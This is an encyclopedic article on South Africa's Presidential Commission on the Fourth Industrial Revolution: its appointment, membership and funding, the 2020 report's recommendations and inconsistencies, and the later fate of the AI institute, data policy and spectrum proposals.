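# South Africa's Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution

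## How the commission was set up and who sat on it

President Cyril Ramaphosa appointed the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution (PC4IR) on 9 April 2019 to advise South Africa's government on how to respond to artificial intelligence (AI), robotics and other new technologies. Its members came from universities, companies, state bodies and organised labour. The commission submitted its report in August 2020, and its recommendations included a state AI institute, a national data centre and a council to coordinate the work. The government published the report that October.

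South African politicians still mention the commission, often to complain. In *Budget Vote 4*, a speech to parliament, Khusela Diko (2025) said the communications sector veers from the commission's recommendations to a Digital Economy Masterplan and then to a Digital Transformation Roadmap, without one coherent vision. Diko was the President's spokesperson when he appointed the commission. The country still has no national AI policy. The government withdrew a draft in April 2026 and is rewriting it.

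### The idea and its critics

The "fourth industrial revolution", or 4IR, is the idea that AI, robotics, biotechnology and related technologies together form a new industrial era, following those based on steam, electricity and computing. Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum, which gathers political and business leaders in Davos each year, popularised the phrase in 2016. He argued that digital, physical and biological technologies were merging at unprecedented speed.

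The government gazetted the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution's *Summary Report and Recommendations* (2020) together with a much longer diagnostic report. In both, the commissioners amended the definition of the fourth industrial revolution to make it "human-centric". They defined it as an era in which people use "smart, connected and converged Cyber, Physical and Biological systems" and smart business models to reshape social, economic and political life. The commissioners wanted technology to help fight poverty, inequality and unemployment, and thought that pursuing it for its own sake would waste the opportunity. Their amendment changed the definition less than it might seem, because one of the World Economic Forum's own descriptions, which they quoted, already promised an "inclusive, human-centred future".

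Some scholars deny that a fourth industrial revolution (4IR) is under way. In *Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a 'Fourth Industrial Revolution'*, Ian Moll (2023) surveyed more than 320 websites and some 150 journal articles to see which technologies people assign to the 4IR, then traced the origins of the most popular ones. The first digitally programmed industrial robot began operating in a Connecticut foundry in 1961, and the first artificial neural network able to learn patterns dates from 1957. In the early 1980s, staff at Carnegie Mellon University built an early "internet of things" by fitting a vending machine with switches so that they could check from their desks whether it had cold drinks. Moll argues that an industrial revolution transforms the whole of society and must include a technological revolution. Because he sees the 4IR technologies as gradual extensions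 of the computing revolution, he concludes that there is no technological revolution at present, and therefore no industrial one.

Tshilidzi Marwala, an AI researcher and the commission's former deputy chair, replied to Moll in the same journal. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution has arrived*, Marwala (2023) conceded that much of the technology looks like an evolution of what came before, but argued that even old technologies can make a revolution through their scale and social effect. His main evidence was the Covid-19 pandemic, when universities and firms moved online within weeks and health researchers used AI to spot clusters of disease. His argument is a fair objection to Moll's method, since steam engines were also decades old before they changed how most people worked. Marwala is less convincing when he treats the spread of national 4IR plans and the dominance of the phrase as signs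 that the revolution is real. They show only that governments took Schwab seriously, and Marwala had helped to write one of the plans. But Moll's case has aged badly on AI, because he finished the article in 2022, before ChatGPT and its successors came into general use.

Critics also objected to where the idea came from. Moll's earlier article, *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, called the concept an ideology that Schwab formulated and that serves the interests of elites. In *Fourth Industrial Revolution no quick fix*, Alison Gillwald (2019), an adjunct professor of public governance at the University of Cape Town, described the Forum's use of the phrase as one of the most successful lobbying instruments of the time, because it filled a vacuum in countries that had not worked out what future they wanted. Her example was a framework that Accenture, a consultancy and partner of the Forum,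 had prepared for the communications department. In it, Accenture promised R5 trillion in social and economic value and four million jobs over a decade, but did not show how it had calculated these figures. Some 700,000 young South Africans were entering the job market each year, and Gillwald cited an estimate that absorbing them would take economic growth of around 10%, compared with the 1.5% forecast for 2019.

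Official documents support her account of where the idea came from. The commission's concept paper relied on a Forum ranking that classed South Africa as "nascent", meaning that it had a limited production base and was at risk for the future. Welcoming the new commissioners in *4IR Presidential Commission Induction*, the communications minister, Stella Ndabeni-Abrahams, presented the R5 trillion figure as the key finding of a framework that came out of a partnership with the Forum. Vukani Mngxati of Accenture was among the commissioners she addressed.

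The commission answered sceptics by arguing that a country which sits out an industrial revolution falls behind. The commissioners wrote that South Africa had taken little part in the first three and that its growth had suffered. The steam engine reached the country sixty years after its invention in Britain, and the internet took about seven years to arrive. (They also put South Africa's first commercial flight sixty years behind that of the United States, which cannot be right, because South African Airways began in 1934, three decades after the Wright brothers first flew.) They thought the fast pace of change and the weakening of borders made it easier to join in this time. Chris Adendorff, a commissioner from Nelson Mandela University, admitted to The BRICS Post that there was "a lot of hype" and regretted that only about twenty countries had appointed a commission of this kind.

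This is a reasonable argument for adopting new technology, and Moll could accept most of it while rejecting the label. But it does not address Gillwald's worry that advanced technology would deepen South Africa's inequalities unless the state first dealt with poor schooling, costly networks and weak regulation. Existing policy already aimed to fix these problems but had failed to.

### From announcement to appointment

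Ramaphosa first promised the commission in his 2018 State of the Nation Address, calling it the Digital Industrial Revolution Commission. On 4 December 2018, the Department of Telecommunications and Postal Services, a predecessor of today's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies, published its *Invitation to Nominate Candidates for the Presidential Commission on Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018). The public had until 10 December to submit names. The minister later said that about 700 applications arrived.

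On 7 February 2019 Ramaphosa told parliament that the commission would be a "national overarching advisory mechanism on digital transformation". ITWeb's *South Africa's Ramaphosa appoints 4IR commission* (2019) reported this the next day, although the Presidency did not announce the members until 9 April. Its statement, *President appoints Commission on Fourth Industrial Revolution*, listed thirty commissioners, with Ramaphosa as chair and Marwala as deputy.

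Their terms of reference had nine points. The largest task was an integrated national strategy and plan, with detailed measures to make farming, finance, mining, manufacturing and information technology globally competitive. The other eight points asked for advice or recommendations on:

- a research and development programme
- skills and the future of work
- infrastructure for the digital economy
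- an institutional framework to coordinate 4IR programmes
- inclusion and the digital divide
- innovation, entrepreneurship and small businesses
- strategies for raising resources
- ways to measure the effect of it all

The final terms gave the commission no power to decide, spend or instruct. Under the draft terms of December 2018, the commission was to "mobilise resources", but in the final version it could only advise on how to do so. Ndabeni-Abrahams told the commissioners at their induction that they would also coordinate, monitor and evaluate 4IR initiatives, but the nine points do not include that role. The draft described the commission as a "voluntary association" that would meet twice a year, and left its membership and lifespan to the President.

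Charley Lewis, an independent analyst, told Simnikiwe Mzekandaba (2019), in *Government pins hopes on 4IR commission*, that the new body would need a high profile, resources and "teeth" to avoid the fate of earlier ones. The National Broadband Advisory Council had drifted and then collapsed after most of its key members resigned, and the government had not implemented many recommendations of a review panel on technology policy. Lewis added that two meetings a year left little scope for real work.

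### The members

The Presidency's *Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2022), the list of profiles that accompanied the appointments, classes twelve of the original thirty commissioners as private sector. The telecoms and technology firms represented included Vodacom, Cisco, Accenture and the pay-television group MultiChoice. The founders and small-business people included Nomso Kana, a nuclear scientist who had gone into broadband, and S'onqoba Vuba, a 24-year-old data scientist. Four commissioners worked at universities and two at state research councils. Organised labour had one seat, held by Ben Venter of the union federation COSATU, and local government had one, held by Xolile George of the South African Local Government Association. Other members came from the central bank, the state transport company Transnet and an association of women farmers. Only ten of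 the thirty were women, although the Presidency spoke of a balance of gender. Twenty came from Gauteng, the province of Johannesburg and Pretoria.

A few members were particularly influential. Marwala was vice-chancellor of the University of Johannesburg, which had campaigned for the 4IR idea since 2017. Bernie Fanaroff, a radio astronomer, had led South Africa's part in the Square Kilometre Array, an international radio telescope. Shameel Joosub ran Vodacom. Andile Ngcaba, founder and chairman of the investment firm Convergence Partners, had earlier been the top civil servant in the old Department of Communications. Rob Shuter, chief executive of Vodacom's major rival, MTN Group, was not on the April list but was leading one of the commission's working groups by June.

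Shuter's late arrival helps to explain why sources disagree about the size of the commission. The 2020 report names three members whom the Presidency had not announced in April 2019: Shuter, Mpho Dagada and Aubrey Tshabalala, for whom it gives no post. They bring the original thirty to 33, the figure that both Ramaphosa and the minister cite in their prefaces, though the executive summary still gives thirty. Two lists of members in the report have 32 names each, as one omits Busisiwe Mbuyisa of Standard Bank and the other omits Marinda Kellerman, an agricultural researcher. Both lists include Vuba, although she had resigned by then. The government newspaper Vuk'uzenzele (2020) gave the number as 34, perhaps because it counted the President.

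### How it worked and who helped to pay

The commissioners held their first work session on 8 June 2019 at the University of Johannesburg and divided themselves into six workstreams. The South African Government's *Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution meets to establish a roadmap* (2019) gives the chairs:

| Workstream | Chair | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and resources | Andile Ngcaba | Convergence Partners |
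| Research, technology and innovation | Thulani Dlamini | Council for Scientific and Industrial Research |
| Economic and social impact | Rob Shuter | MTN Group |
| Human capital and the future of work | Beth Arendse | Leaders in Motion Academy |
| Industrialisation and commercialisation | Nomvula Mkhonza | SA Women in Farming |
| Policy and legislation | Charmaine Houvet | Cisco |

By November there were eight, after the commission added one on capital markets and financing and another on integration, programme management and communications. Officials from several national departments served as the secretariat, led by the communications department. Jeanette Morwane was the first head of the secretariat, followed by Alfred Mashishi, who had collected the nominations in 2018.

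Ramaphosa was formally the commission's chairperson throughout, and he signed the report's preface in that role. But in her remarks in the same report, the minister, Ndabeni-Abrahams, wrote that once the members were in place, the President "delegated his role as the Chairperson" to her office and directed her to find the resources, including a secretariat. The draft terms had allowed the President to name someone to chair in his place. She also chaired a committee of ministers on the 4IR, according to the parliamentary record on People's Assembly. She therefore led the commission while also being responsible for acting on much of its advice, and her own officials ran its office. Such an arrangement can speed a report through government, but it also makes it awkward for commissioners to criticise the department.

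The commission got some of its resources from outside the state. In its acknowledgements, it thanked MTN Group, Vodacom South Africa, the University of Johannesburg and the University of Pretoria for help with its "resourcing needs". It gave no amounts and did not say whether the help was money, staff or something else. The leaders of the first three, Shuter, Joosub and Marwala, sat on the commission; the published profiles list no one from Pretoria. The two phone companies had a clear conflict of interest, because the commission was advising on the infrastructure and regulation of their market.

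Criticism of the companies' role predated that disclosure and concerned who led the work. In a July 2019 newspaper article, *4IR in South Africa is too important to remain the domain of the elite*, Gillwald objected that the commission was setting up the same working committees as earlier policy processes, with similar "captains of industry" at the helm. Three of the six chairs, Ngcaba, Shuter and Houvet, fit that description, and a Cisco lobbyist was an odd choice to lead on legislation. The other three chairs came from a research council, a training academy and a farmers' association. Joosub called the invitation an honour and told Mzekandaba that the commission would have to make important decisions so that South Africa did not get left behind, although the commission could only make recommendations.

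### The report and afterwards

The commissioners had promised a strategy by March 2020. On 7 November 2019 they gave Ramaphosa a draft of the diagnostic report, and the Presidency announced in *President Cyril Ramaphosa receives draft Diagnostic Report on the Fourth Industrial Revolution* that the final version would be ready by February. The report is dated March 2020, the month South Africa went into lockdown. Ndabeni-Abrahams and Marwala presented the finished recommendations to the President on 6 August 2020. By then the economy was in deep trouble, and according to the Presidency's *Presidential Commission on 4IR presents recommendations to President Ramaphosa* (2020), he urged the commission to put the 4IR at the centre of the recovery from Covid-19.

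Cabinet approved the report in September, according to TechCentral, and the minister announced its release early the next month. The government gazetted it on 23 October 2020, nearly eighteen months after the commission began work. Ndabeni-Abrahams wrote in her remarks that the department had already started an implementation plan, with milestones and dates, and that the report would guide government "for many years to come".

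The commission then received little public attention. Ramaphosa had kept the power to decide how long it would last, and he seems never to have announced its end. Government departments took over responsibility for its proposals, mainly the communications department, whose leadership kept changing. Diko counted sixteen communications ministers since 1994 and told parliament that they had, more often than not, dismantled their predecessors' work. She was speaking for the African National Congress, Ramaphosa's party, which had held the post until 2024.

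## What the 2020 report recommended

The communications minister gazetted the report "for general information", which did not oblige any department to act on it. Cabinet had approved only its publication in September, as Mzekandaba reported in *SA's 4IR roadmap gets Cabinet nod* (2020). The gazette is more than 200 pages long. It opens with a summary report, which has eight recommendations and a one-page roadmap. The diagnostic report that follows contains most of the evidence and its own recommendations, which do not always match those in the summary.

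### The diagnosis

The Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution started from poverty, unemployment and inequality, which the government had promised in its National Development Plan to overcome by 2030. The plan assumed growth of 5.4% a year, but the economy had grown by about 2% a year between 2010 and 2018. The commissioners put the "real" unemployment rate at nearly 39%. The richest tenth of South Africans owned 71% of the country's wealth, and the poorest 60% owned 7%.

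The commissioners saw weak skills as the main constraint on growth. In an international reading test in 2016, 78% of South African pupils in grade four could not understand what they read, and the country came last of fifty. About 60% of children who start school drop out before the final grade. The education department had already checked its curriculum with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and found that it covered critical thinking, creativity and the other abilities thought to matter in new jobs. The commissioners concluded that the problem was probably the teaching. Yet elsewhere in the report they wanted to start preparing young people by reviewing the curriculum and adding subjects such as machine learning.

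Public finances were too weak for the state to invest directly in new industries or own them. The commissioners recommended that the state instead use its position as the country's largest buyer, so that government orders for health, education and policing would give new firms their first market. They criticised the Industrial Policy Action Plan, the trade and industry department's main programme, because it treated digital technology as one component among many. The plan supported cars, clothing, plastics and other established sectors, most of which sold little to the state, so government had no direct way to influence them. It also spread investment widely, without a short list of priorities.

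### What the commission took from other countries

The diagnostic report reviews thirteen countries, from China and the United States to Kenya and Tunisia. India's AI programme, run by a government think tank whose council the prime minister chairs, focuses on farming, health, education and transport. Japan's "Society 5.0" aims to use technology to ease the effects of an ageing population. Singapore aimed to train 20,000 officials in data science, and to have an AI project under way in every ministry by 2023.

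The commissioners drew eight principles, which they called pillars, from cases like these. They said a strategy should respond to failings in public services and be run by a high-level body spanning several ministries. Governments should attend to regulation and ethics, fund experiments with companies, use private firms' abilities and retrain workers. They should also commit to particular technologies and choose areas in which to lead the world.

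The commissioners advised specialising and criticised the industrial plan for lacking a short list of priorities, but they proposed AI applications in health, agriculture, education, energy, manufacturing, tourism and information technology, "amongst others". The diagnostic report's review of foreign strategies gives Canada only two sentences, although Canada's coordinated group of AI research institutes was an obvious model for what the commission went on to propose. In the summary report, the commissioners noted that most foreign strategies concentrated on AI and therefore chose to highlight countries with other interests, such as manufacturing in Germany and Malaysia.

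### The eight recommendations

The summary report begins with human capacity. It recommends short courses that people could combine, and could enter or leave at any point in their working lives. It asks the Human Resources Development Council, an existing advisory body, to oversee this redesign as a priority project for 2020, with a Digital and Future Skills Forum leading the work. The report appeared in the gazette ten weeks before the end of that year. It also recommends mass training schemes in manufacturing, farming, tourism and the creative industries.

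The commission's advice on schools was inconsistent. In the summary report it preferred teaching computational thinking to handing out devices, but in the diagnostic report it recommended that every school get internet access, at least 25 computers, a printer, a room for robotics and a basic set of music and art equipment. A poor province that could afford only one approach would not have known which to choose.

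The commissioners wanted much of the training to go through the sector education and training authorities, public bodies that fund training in each industry from a levy on employers. These authorities would set aside part of their budgets for 4IR skills, under a new framework to guide spending and priorities, with changes to the law where necessary. Working through them made some sense, because 72% of people on the programmes they supported finished them, compared with about 60% at technical colleges and 36% at community colleges.

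The commissioners defined the skills people would need very broadly, including creativity, negotiation and empathy as well as digital literacy. Officials would therefore have struggled to say which courses counted, and an authority could have relabelled many of its existing ones. The commissioners also said the country needed to find out how many people to train, and in which skills, "before allocating numbers and budget".

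The second recommendation was to set up an AI institute. The commissioners called AI a "bedrock technology" and wanted the ability to research and apply it to be "embedded within the state". The institute would produce new knowledge, develop applications for the sectors listed above and train people from various parts of society. It would also have to ensure that AI had a positive social impact.

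The commission's reasons are spread across both reports. It believed that the gains from the new era would go more to those who owned and managed data than to those with the best science or machines, and that people would keep control of the economy through their ability to design, deploy and manage AI. Most of the technologies were still young, so South Africa could help develop them instead of waiting to import finished products. The commission therefore wanted the state to do more to collect and analyse data. Its purchasing policy is another reason, because a government that hopes to shape an industry through its orders needs staff who can tell a good AI product from a bad one.

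This is a sound case for having AI expertise in government but a weaker one for a single institute, because academic research, running public services and mass training need different staff and incentives. The one-paragraph recommendation does not specify a parent department, size or budget. The commissioners also left some doubt about where the institute should sit, since they wrote elsewhere that research capability belonged "within the state and institutions of learning".

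For manufacturing, which was in decline, the commission proposed a state-led research initiative on advanced production methods and new materials. The initiative would absorb the science department's Advanced Manufacturing Technology Strategy and work on areas such as energy storage, housing and electric vehicles.

The commission had two aims for data that can conflict: giving officials accurate citizen data in standard formats to run digital services, and releasing anonymised datasets so that outsiders could work on public problems. The need for standards was clear in health, where the nine provinces had more than 42 separate information systems that could not work together. Combining records makes services easier to run but also makes a breach more damaging. To keep the data secure, the commission wanted to strengthen Comsec, a state cybersecurity company, and explore appointing a chief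 data officer.

To encourage new industries, the commissioners recommended simpler patent registration, lower costs for small businesses, and subsidies and tax breaks for firms that acquire advanced technology. They suggested a public-private fund for young companies that private investors neglected. They also wanted the state to regulate and tax foreign platforms properly. They insisted that South Africa could afford the infrastructure they recommended only if technology companies stopped shifting their profits to tax havens.

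The infrastructure recommendation covers mobile, physical, computing and digital networks, which the commissioners wanted planned together with electricity, water and roads. Under the proposals in the diagnostic report, builders would install fibre in every new building as they do water pipes, and nobody could move in until it met a minimum standard. The commissioners also wanted more undersea cable along the south coast to attract operators of very large data centres. Cables landing on the west coast could carry 300 terabits per second and those on the east coast 149. The two cables joining the coasts would carry about 48, nearly all of it on a line not due until 2021.

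The commissioners asked for a regulatory environment "adapted to enable the desired progress", with particular attention to intellectual property and fair competition among platforms. They said legislators and senior officials would first need training in science and technology. They named five acts as examples to review, covering space affairs, the national space agency, the broadcasting-signal company Sentech, disaster management and the weather service. This is a strange selection for a country about to write its first AI policy, although those bodies hold useful data and the commissioners were interested in shared ownership of it.

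The last recommendation was a coordination council that would bring together government, business, labour, universities and small firms. It would prevent duplication and work with the departments that had to carry out the programmes. Some state teams and budgets might merge. The council was the commission's response to a lesson from other countries, that a high-level body should be in charge. However, the recommendation does not specify who would appoint or chair the council, or whether it could overrule a minister.

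### Three lists

The diagnostic report lists eight "major" recommendations in its executive summary and seven "key" ones in Chapter Nine. The eight differ from those in the summary report, so anyone trying to carry out the report had to decide which recommendations to follow.

| Subject | Summary report | Diagnostic report, executive summary | Diagnostic report, Chapter Nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Invest in human capacity | Prepare for the future of work | Invest in human capacity |
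| AI | AI institute | National institute for AI | One "creative" institute for AI, big data, blockchain and cybersecurity |
| Cybersecurity | Strengthen Comsec | National cybersecurity institute | Part of the same institute |
| Data | Secure citizen data and open datasets | National data centre; research theme on data policy | State ownership of strategic data; secure citizen data |
| Manufacturing | State-led research initiative | Not listed | Not listed |
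| Incentives | For new industries | For uses of 4IR technologies | For new industries and uses |
| Infrastructure | Build and integrate networks | Competitive connectivity | Build networks and own some of them |
| Law | Update regulation | Review all legislation | Update regulation |
| Coordination | Coordination council | Not listed | Not listed |
| Public participation | Not listed | Not listed | Platforms for citizens |

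Some of these differences are only wording, but others would change what officials had to build and pay for. To improve cybersecurity, a minister could cite the commission in support of strengthening an existing company, founding a new institute or making cybersecurity a branch of the AI institute. Chapter Nine proposes that the country own large data centres, a fibre network and undersea cables. But the summary report warns that weak finances limit what the state can own, and the commissioners quoted a draft World Bank report that criticised government for relying too much on its own resources to build networks.

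The coordination council appears only in the summary report's list, although it would have had to settle such conflicts. The minister added to the confusion by writing in the report that it recommended eight "work-streams", the word for the commission's working groups. In SAnews' *4IR Commission Report Recommendations gazetted* (2020), she spoke of "eight key priorities".

### Ethics, regulation and jobs

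The report is much stronger on promoting AI than on controlling it. None of the summary report's eight recommendations would require anyone to test an AI system before using it, explain an automated decision or hear a complaint about one. Few governments had such rules in 2020, and the European Commission did not propose its AI Act until the following year. But the commissioners did warn that decisions based on inaccurate data could harm people, that digitisation gives governments and firms more power to watch them, and that a few owners of data or patents could become monopolies.

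The 2020 report included ethics among eight principles taken from abroad. As an example of good practice, it cited draft guidelines for trustworthy AI, which it credited to "Japan's High-Level Expert Group". That group advised the European Commission. The mistake matters a little, because a South African official looking for a model would have gone to the wrong government.

The clearest safeguard in the diagnostic report concerns work. The commissioners followed a global commission set up by the International Labour Organization in supporting a "human-in-command" approach, in which people take the final decisions that affect workers. They also called for rules on the use of data and on accountability for algorithms in the workplace. The passage is easy to miss because it is badly paraphrased and calls artificial intelligence "man-made consciousness".

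The commissioners wrote that fundamental human rights were now tied to data protection, and they wanted one integrated data policy instead of separate departmental efforts. But they treated data chiefly as an economic asset, calling it "the new gold". The five acts they named for review did not include South Africa's existing general privacy law, the Protection of Personal Information Act. Most of that act took effect in July 2020, after the date on the diagnostic report but before the report was published.

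The commissioners worried that slow lawmaking would hold the country back. They argued that rules should be adaptive, since new technology would probably arrive before a policy cycle ended. They wanted a fast-track policy for 5G networks and checks on new regulations for unnecessary compliance costs. The summary report approves of publicly funded experiments with private companies, which is the closest it comes to proposing a regulatory sandbox, where firms try out products under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply. Such experiments can show whether a product works, but a sandbox also helps the regulator learn what to forbid. The commissioners also asked for wide consultation and a socio-economic assessment of every new policy, both of which would take time.

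The commissioners estimated that about 60% of South African workers were in roles made up largely of tasks that machines could do. They expected more jobs overall eventually, but only after a period of displacement that would hurt the least educated workers most. Their figures for other places are hard to use because they didn't explain why the estimates differed so widely. They reported that automation threatened 47% of workers in the United States but only 9% of jobs in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States. Such gaps arise when some researchers judge whole occupations and others judge the separate tasks within them.

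For people who lost their jobs, the commission proposed retraining, possibly with money from the unemployment insurance fund, and new work in the creative, "circular" and social economies. It also supported guaranteeing adequate pay, limits on hours and safe conditions for every worker, including people who find jobs through apps. Of these proposals, only retraining was among the summary report's eight recommendations. Retraining was easier to recommend than new jobs, but with unemployment near 39%, retrained workers would still need vacancies to fill.

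### First reactions, costs and deadlines

Early readers disagreed about what kind of document the report was. Mzekandaba (2020), in *It's time for a revolution*, described it as a blueprint, and the law firm Michalsons told clients that it set out the country's strategy. Ziyanda Ngcobo, a lawyer at Webber Wentzel, was more cautious, calling the recommendations strategic but saying that agile policy and regulation would have to follow. Ngcobo's reading fits the text better, because the commissioners described their consultations in the acknowledgements as "just the starting point" on the way to a national strategy, although an integrated strategy and plan had been the first item in their terms of reference.

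The roadmap also lacks detail. It provides for a period to review and adopt the recommendations, the creation of the coordination council, and then, under heading after heading, the development of "detailed implementation strategies". The commissioners asked for clear accountability and a timeframe that everyone could monitor. But the summary report gives no cost for any of its eight recommendations, and the only calendar date among them is the 2020 target for redesigning skills training. A few would obviously be the responsibility of a particular body, such as Comsec or the science department. For skills, the diagnostic report lists possible sources of money, including the training levy and a fund for extending telecoms access, but gives no amounts.

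The report was gazetted in October 2020 before editing was finished. Its chapter on skills still contains the phrase "initial thoughts in this first draft of our report" and a promise of meetings with experts to develop a specific strategy.

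## What became of the AI institute and the other proposals

The commission could only advise, so what happened to its proposals depended on government departments and their budgets. The main questions about each proposal are whether the government adopted it, funded it and built anything, and whether the commission was the cause. The commission's influence is often the hardest to establish, because the commissioners took up several plans that officials already had.

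Much of the evidence comes from the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Annual Report for the 2024 / 2025 Financial Year* (2025). The department is describing its own work, but state auditors check its performance figures, and it admits to missing six of its 25 targets.

### The AI institute

The AI institute has the clearest link to the commission. The department launched the Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Africa (AIISA) with the University of Johannesburg and Tshwane University of Technology on 30 November 2022, two years after the government gazetted the 2020 report. Ramaphosa attended the launch. The organisers of the trade fair AI Expo Africa traced the institute directly to the commission's advice in *Launch of the Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Africa*. Marwala, the commission's deputy chair, was still running the University of Johannesburg,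 which had helped to resource the commission. The university was a plausible host because it already had an institute for intelligent systems, but this meant that one of the commission's main proposals benefited one of its supporters.

In a statement carried by Bizcommunity, Cabinet promised that the institute would stimulate growth, address unemployment and expand the teaching of robotics and coding in public schools. The two founding hubs announced twelve "catalytic projects". The Johannesburg hub's nine included AI for mining, a government cloud, a biometric system, AI training for public servants and a "coal renewal programme". The Tshwane hub's three covered manufacturing, healthcare and farming. Some of the projects, such as the government cloud, would need a large budget and a department willing to use the result, which a university research group cannot supply by itself. It is unclear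 whether the hubs have finished any of the twelve.

A third hub opened in February 2024 at the Central University of Technology in the Free State. Each hub was linked to particular parts of the economy (Mzekandaba, 2024, *SA opens Africa's first military-focused AI hub*), but the division was not very strict. The Johannesburg and Tshwane hubs both covered manufacturing, and both had announced a farming project. Mondli Gungubele, then the communications minister, wanted further hubs for water and waste, the energy transition, the built environment, health, telecoms, media and languages. There is no clear record of whether any of these has opened.

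Gungubele launched the fourth hub, the Defence Artificial Intelligence Research Unit, in May 2024 at the South African Military Academy in Saldanha. The academy houses Stellenbosch University's Faculty of Military Science, and the unit planned to draw on the university, the government and private companies. According to AI Expo Africa's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Research Unit (DAIRU) opens in South Africa*, its work would include cyber resilience, border and maritime security, and action against trafficking. Lieutenant General Michael Ramantswana, the defence force's chief of staff, said the military should develop its own AI as well as buy it. The unit's director, Moses Khanyile, warned of a "new global digital arms race" and called for oversight. Gungubele noted that armed forces were seeking to build AI into their weapons, and he also wanted clear guidelines for its military use.

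Much less information is available about what the institute has done since. In the 2024/25 annual report, Solly Malatsi, who succeeded Gungubele as minister, counted its "successful operationalisation" among the year's achievements. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, also praised it. Neither gave a budget, a staff count or an example of a finished project.

The institute's legal form is also unclear. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies lists eleven bodies that report to the minister, with each one's legal basis and source of funds, but the institute is not among them. None of the acts listed in the department's report creates it. In 2024/25 the department recorded transfers to seven public entities, but none to the institute or its host universities.

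The most likely explanation is that the institute is not a separate legal entity but a partnership between hubs that belong to their hosts. The hosts may be paying for the hubs themselves, and the department could have bought work from them under contracts, which would not count as transfers. So the hubs may be busier than they appear from the accounts. But the arrangement makes it hard for parliament to find out what the institute costs or to hold anyone responsible for its results.

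The department's attention soon moved away from the institute. Its performance tables list the establishment of the institute as its AI achievement for 2022/23, followed by an AI plan for 2023/24 and a draft AI policy for 2024/25. The institute is not among the department's stated priorities for 2025/26 to 2027/28.

Three of the four hubs are at universities. The fourth is military, and it is the only one inside the state, where the commissioners had wanted the expertise to be. The commissioners did not include defence among the sectors they named for AI. They did include education, but Mzekandaba's lists of sectors for Johannesburg and Tshwane omit it.

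Spreading the institute across regional hubs has some advantages. Nick Bradshaw, who founded the South African Artificial Intelligence Association, an industry body, welcomed the hubs because he did not want knowledge concentrated in one or two universities. Hubs are also cheaper to start than a new state body, since the buildings and many of the researchers are already there. But they do little to give the civil service its own experts.

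Another of the AI institute's tasks is public training, which is also the job of a much older body, the National Electronic Media Institute of South Africa (NEMISA). In 2024/25 the department gave NEMISA R97 million, and NEMISA trained about 60,000 people in digital literacy and 3,600 in digital technologies.

The institute was also meant to address AI's social impact, but none of the twelve founding projects was about testing or auditing AI systems. Johannesburg planned work on biometrics and criminal justice, two fields where a faulty system can do serious harm.

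### The science department's AI research

The largest identifiable sum of public money for AI research comes from a different department. iAfrica reported that South Africa had invested R484 million over four years in "AI, blockchain, and related technologies", a figure that the science minister, Blade Nzimande, had confirmed in reply to a parliamentary question. The money went to the Foundational Digital Capabilities Research platform and the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAIR), not to the AI institute. The platform is a ten-year programme that the science department started in 2021 with the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research.

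CAIR is a network of university research groups that dates from 2011, eight years before Ramaphosa appointed the commission. Its researchers work on machine learning, AI ethics, cybersecurity and, more recently, speech technology. In *Adopting artificial intelligence for all citizens*, Chiwewe and Marivate counted eight universities in the network. iAfrica later counted nine, including Cape Town, Pretoria, Stellenbosch and Sol Plaatje.

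The R484 million was for more than AI, since the science department's plan for the decade also covers cloud computing, the internet of things, blockchain and quantum computing. The platform received R98.5 million in 2025/26, equal to about 1% of the R10.4 billion announced in the department's *Science, Technology and Innovation announces R10.4 billion budget for 2026/27 financial year*. That was still more than the R62.5 million the communications department spent in 2024/25 on its entire programme for digital skills, online government and AI policy.

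The commission deserves only a little of the credit. Chiwewe and Marivate, two AI researchers who work in South Africa, wrote that the commission's review of foreign strategies had informed the science department's ten-year plan. That is possible, since the platform began the year after the commission reported. But CAIR was a decade old by then, and the department had already published its main policy paper on science and innovation in 2019.

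In 2026 the telecoms company Telkom announced a plan to commit R100m to a new AI institute, unrelated to the state institute (Bizcommunity, *Telkom commits R100m to launch new AI institute in SA*). Whitehead (2026), in *South Africa and China Plan AI Talent Centre*, reported at the end of November that the two countries were preparing a centre to build AI skills and strengthen links with Chinese institutions.

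### The national data centre and open data

The diagnostic report called for a national data centre, and the summary report called for standard citizen data and open datasets. In April 2021, six months after the 2020 report appeared in the gazette, the communications department published a draft data and cloud policy that proposed a state centre for high-performance computing and data processing. The department had also run the commission's secretariat, so the draft policy and the 2020 report probably share some ideas.

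According to the OECD's *Launch of the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Institute of South Africa*, an entry in an international database of AI policies, the government adopted the National Data and Cloud Policy three years later, in 2024, to improve public services, support a digital economy based on data and strengthen infrastructure. The communications department approved an implementation plan in 2024/25, but there is no record that the state has built the data centre.

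South Africa has large computing facilities. The science department funds the National Integrated Cyber Infrastructure System, which gives researchers a supercomputing centre, a fast network and storage for big datasets. This is not the data centre the commission proposed, because it serves research and does not hold citizens' records. iAfrica cited a University of Oxford study that found four AI data centres in South Africa, two of them able to train large models, and none elsewhere in Africa. Those are commercial cloud facilities, whereas the commissioners wanted the country to own large data centres.

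Open data has made less visible progress. Officials described the cloud policy's aim as "secure, efficient, and sovereign management" of data. The only result they reported under the policy for 2024/25 was the approved plan, though they may have released datasets elsewhere. The science department's ten-year plan also supports open data, but mainly for research, which is narrower than what the commission proposed.

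### The open access network and spectrum

In the diagnostic report, the commissioners asked the government to speed up the wireless open access network, which a 2016 white paper had proposed. Any company could rent capacity on this single wholesale network, so small firms could sell mobile services without building their own masts. In October 2020, the month the 2020 report was gazetted, the communications regulator invited applications to run the network. A court set that process aside in 2021 after Telkom challenged it.

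In March 2022 the regulator auctioned spectrum, the radio frequencies that phones use, to six companies for about R14.4 billion. Vodacom and MTN, whose chief executives had both served on the commission, spent the most. There is no sign that the commission brought the auction about, since the government had been trying to license this spectrum for years. The auction gave existing operators more capacity but did not create the open access network, the wholesale competitor that the commissioners had hoped for. There is no record that the regulator has licensed the network since, and the communications department's priorities up to 2027/28 do not include it.

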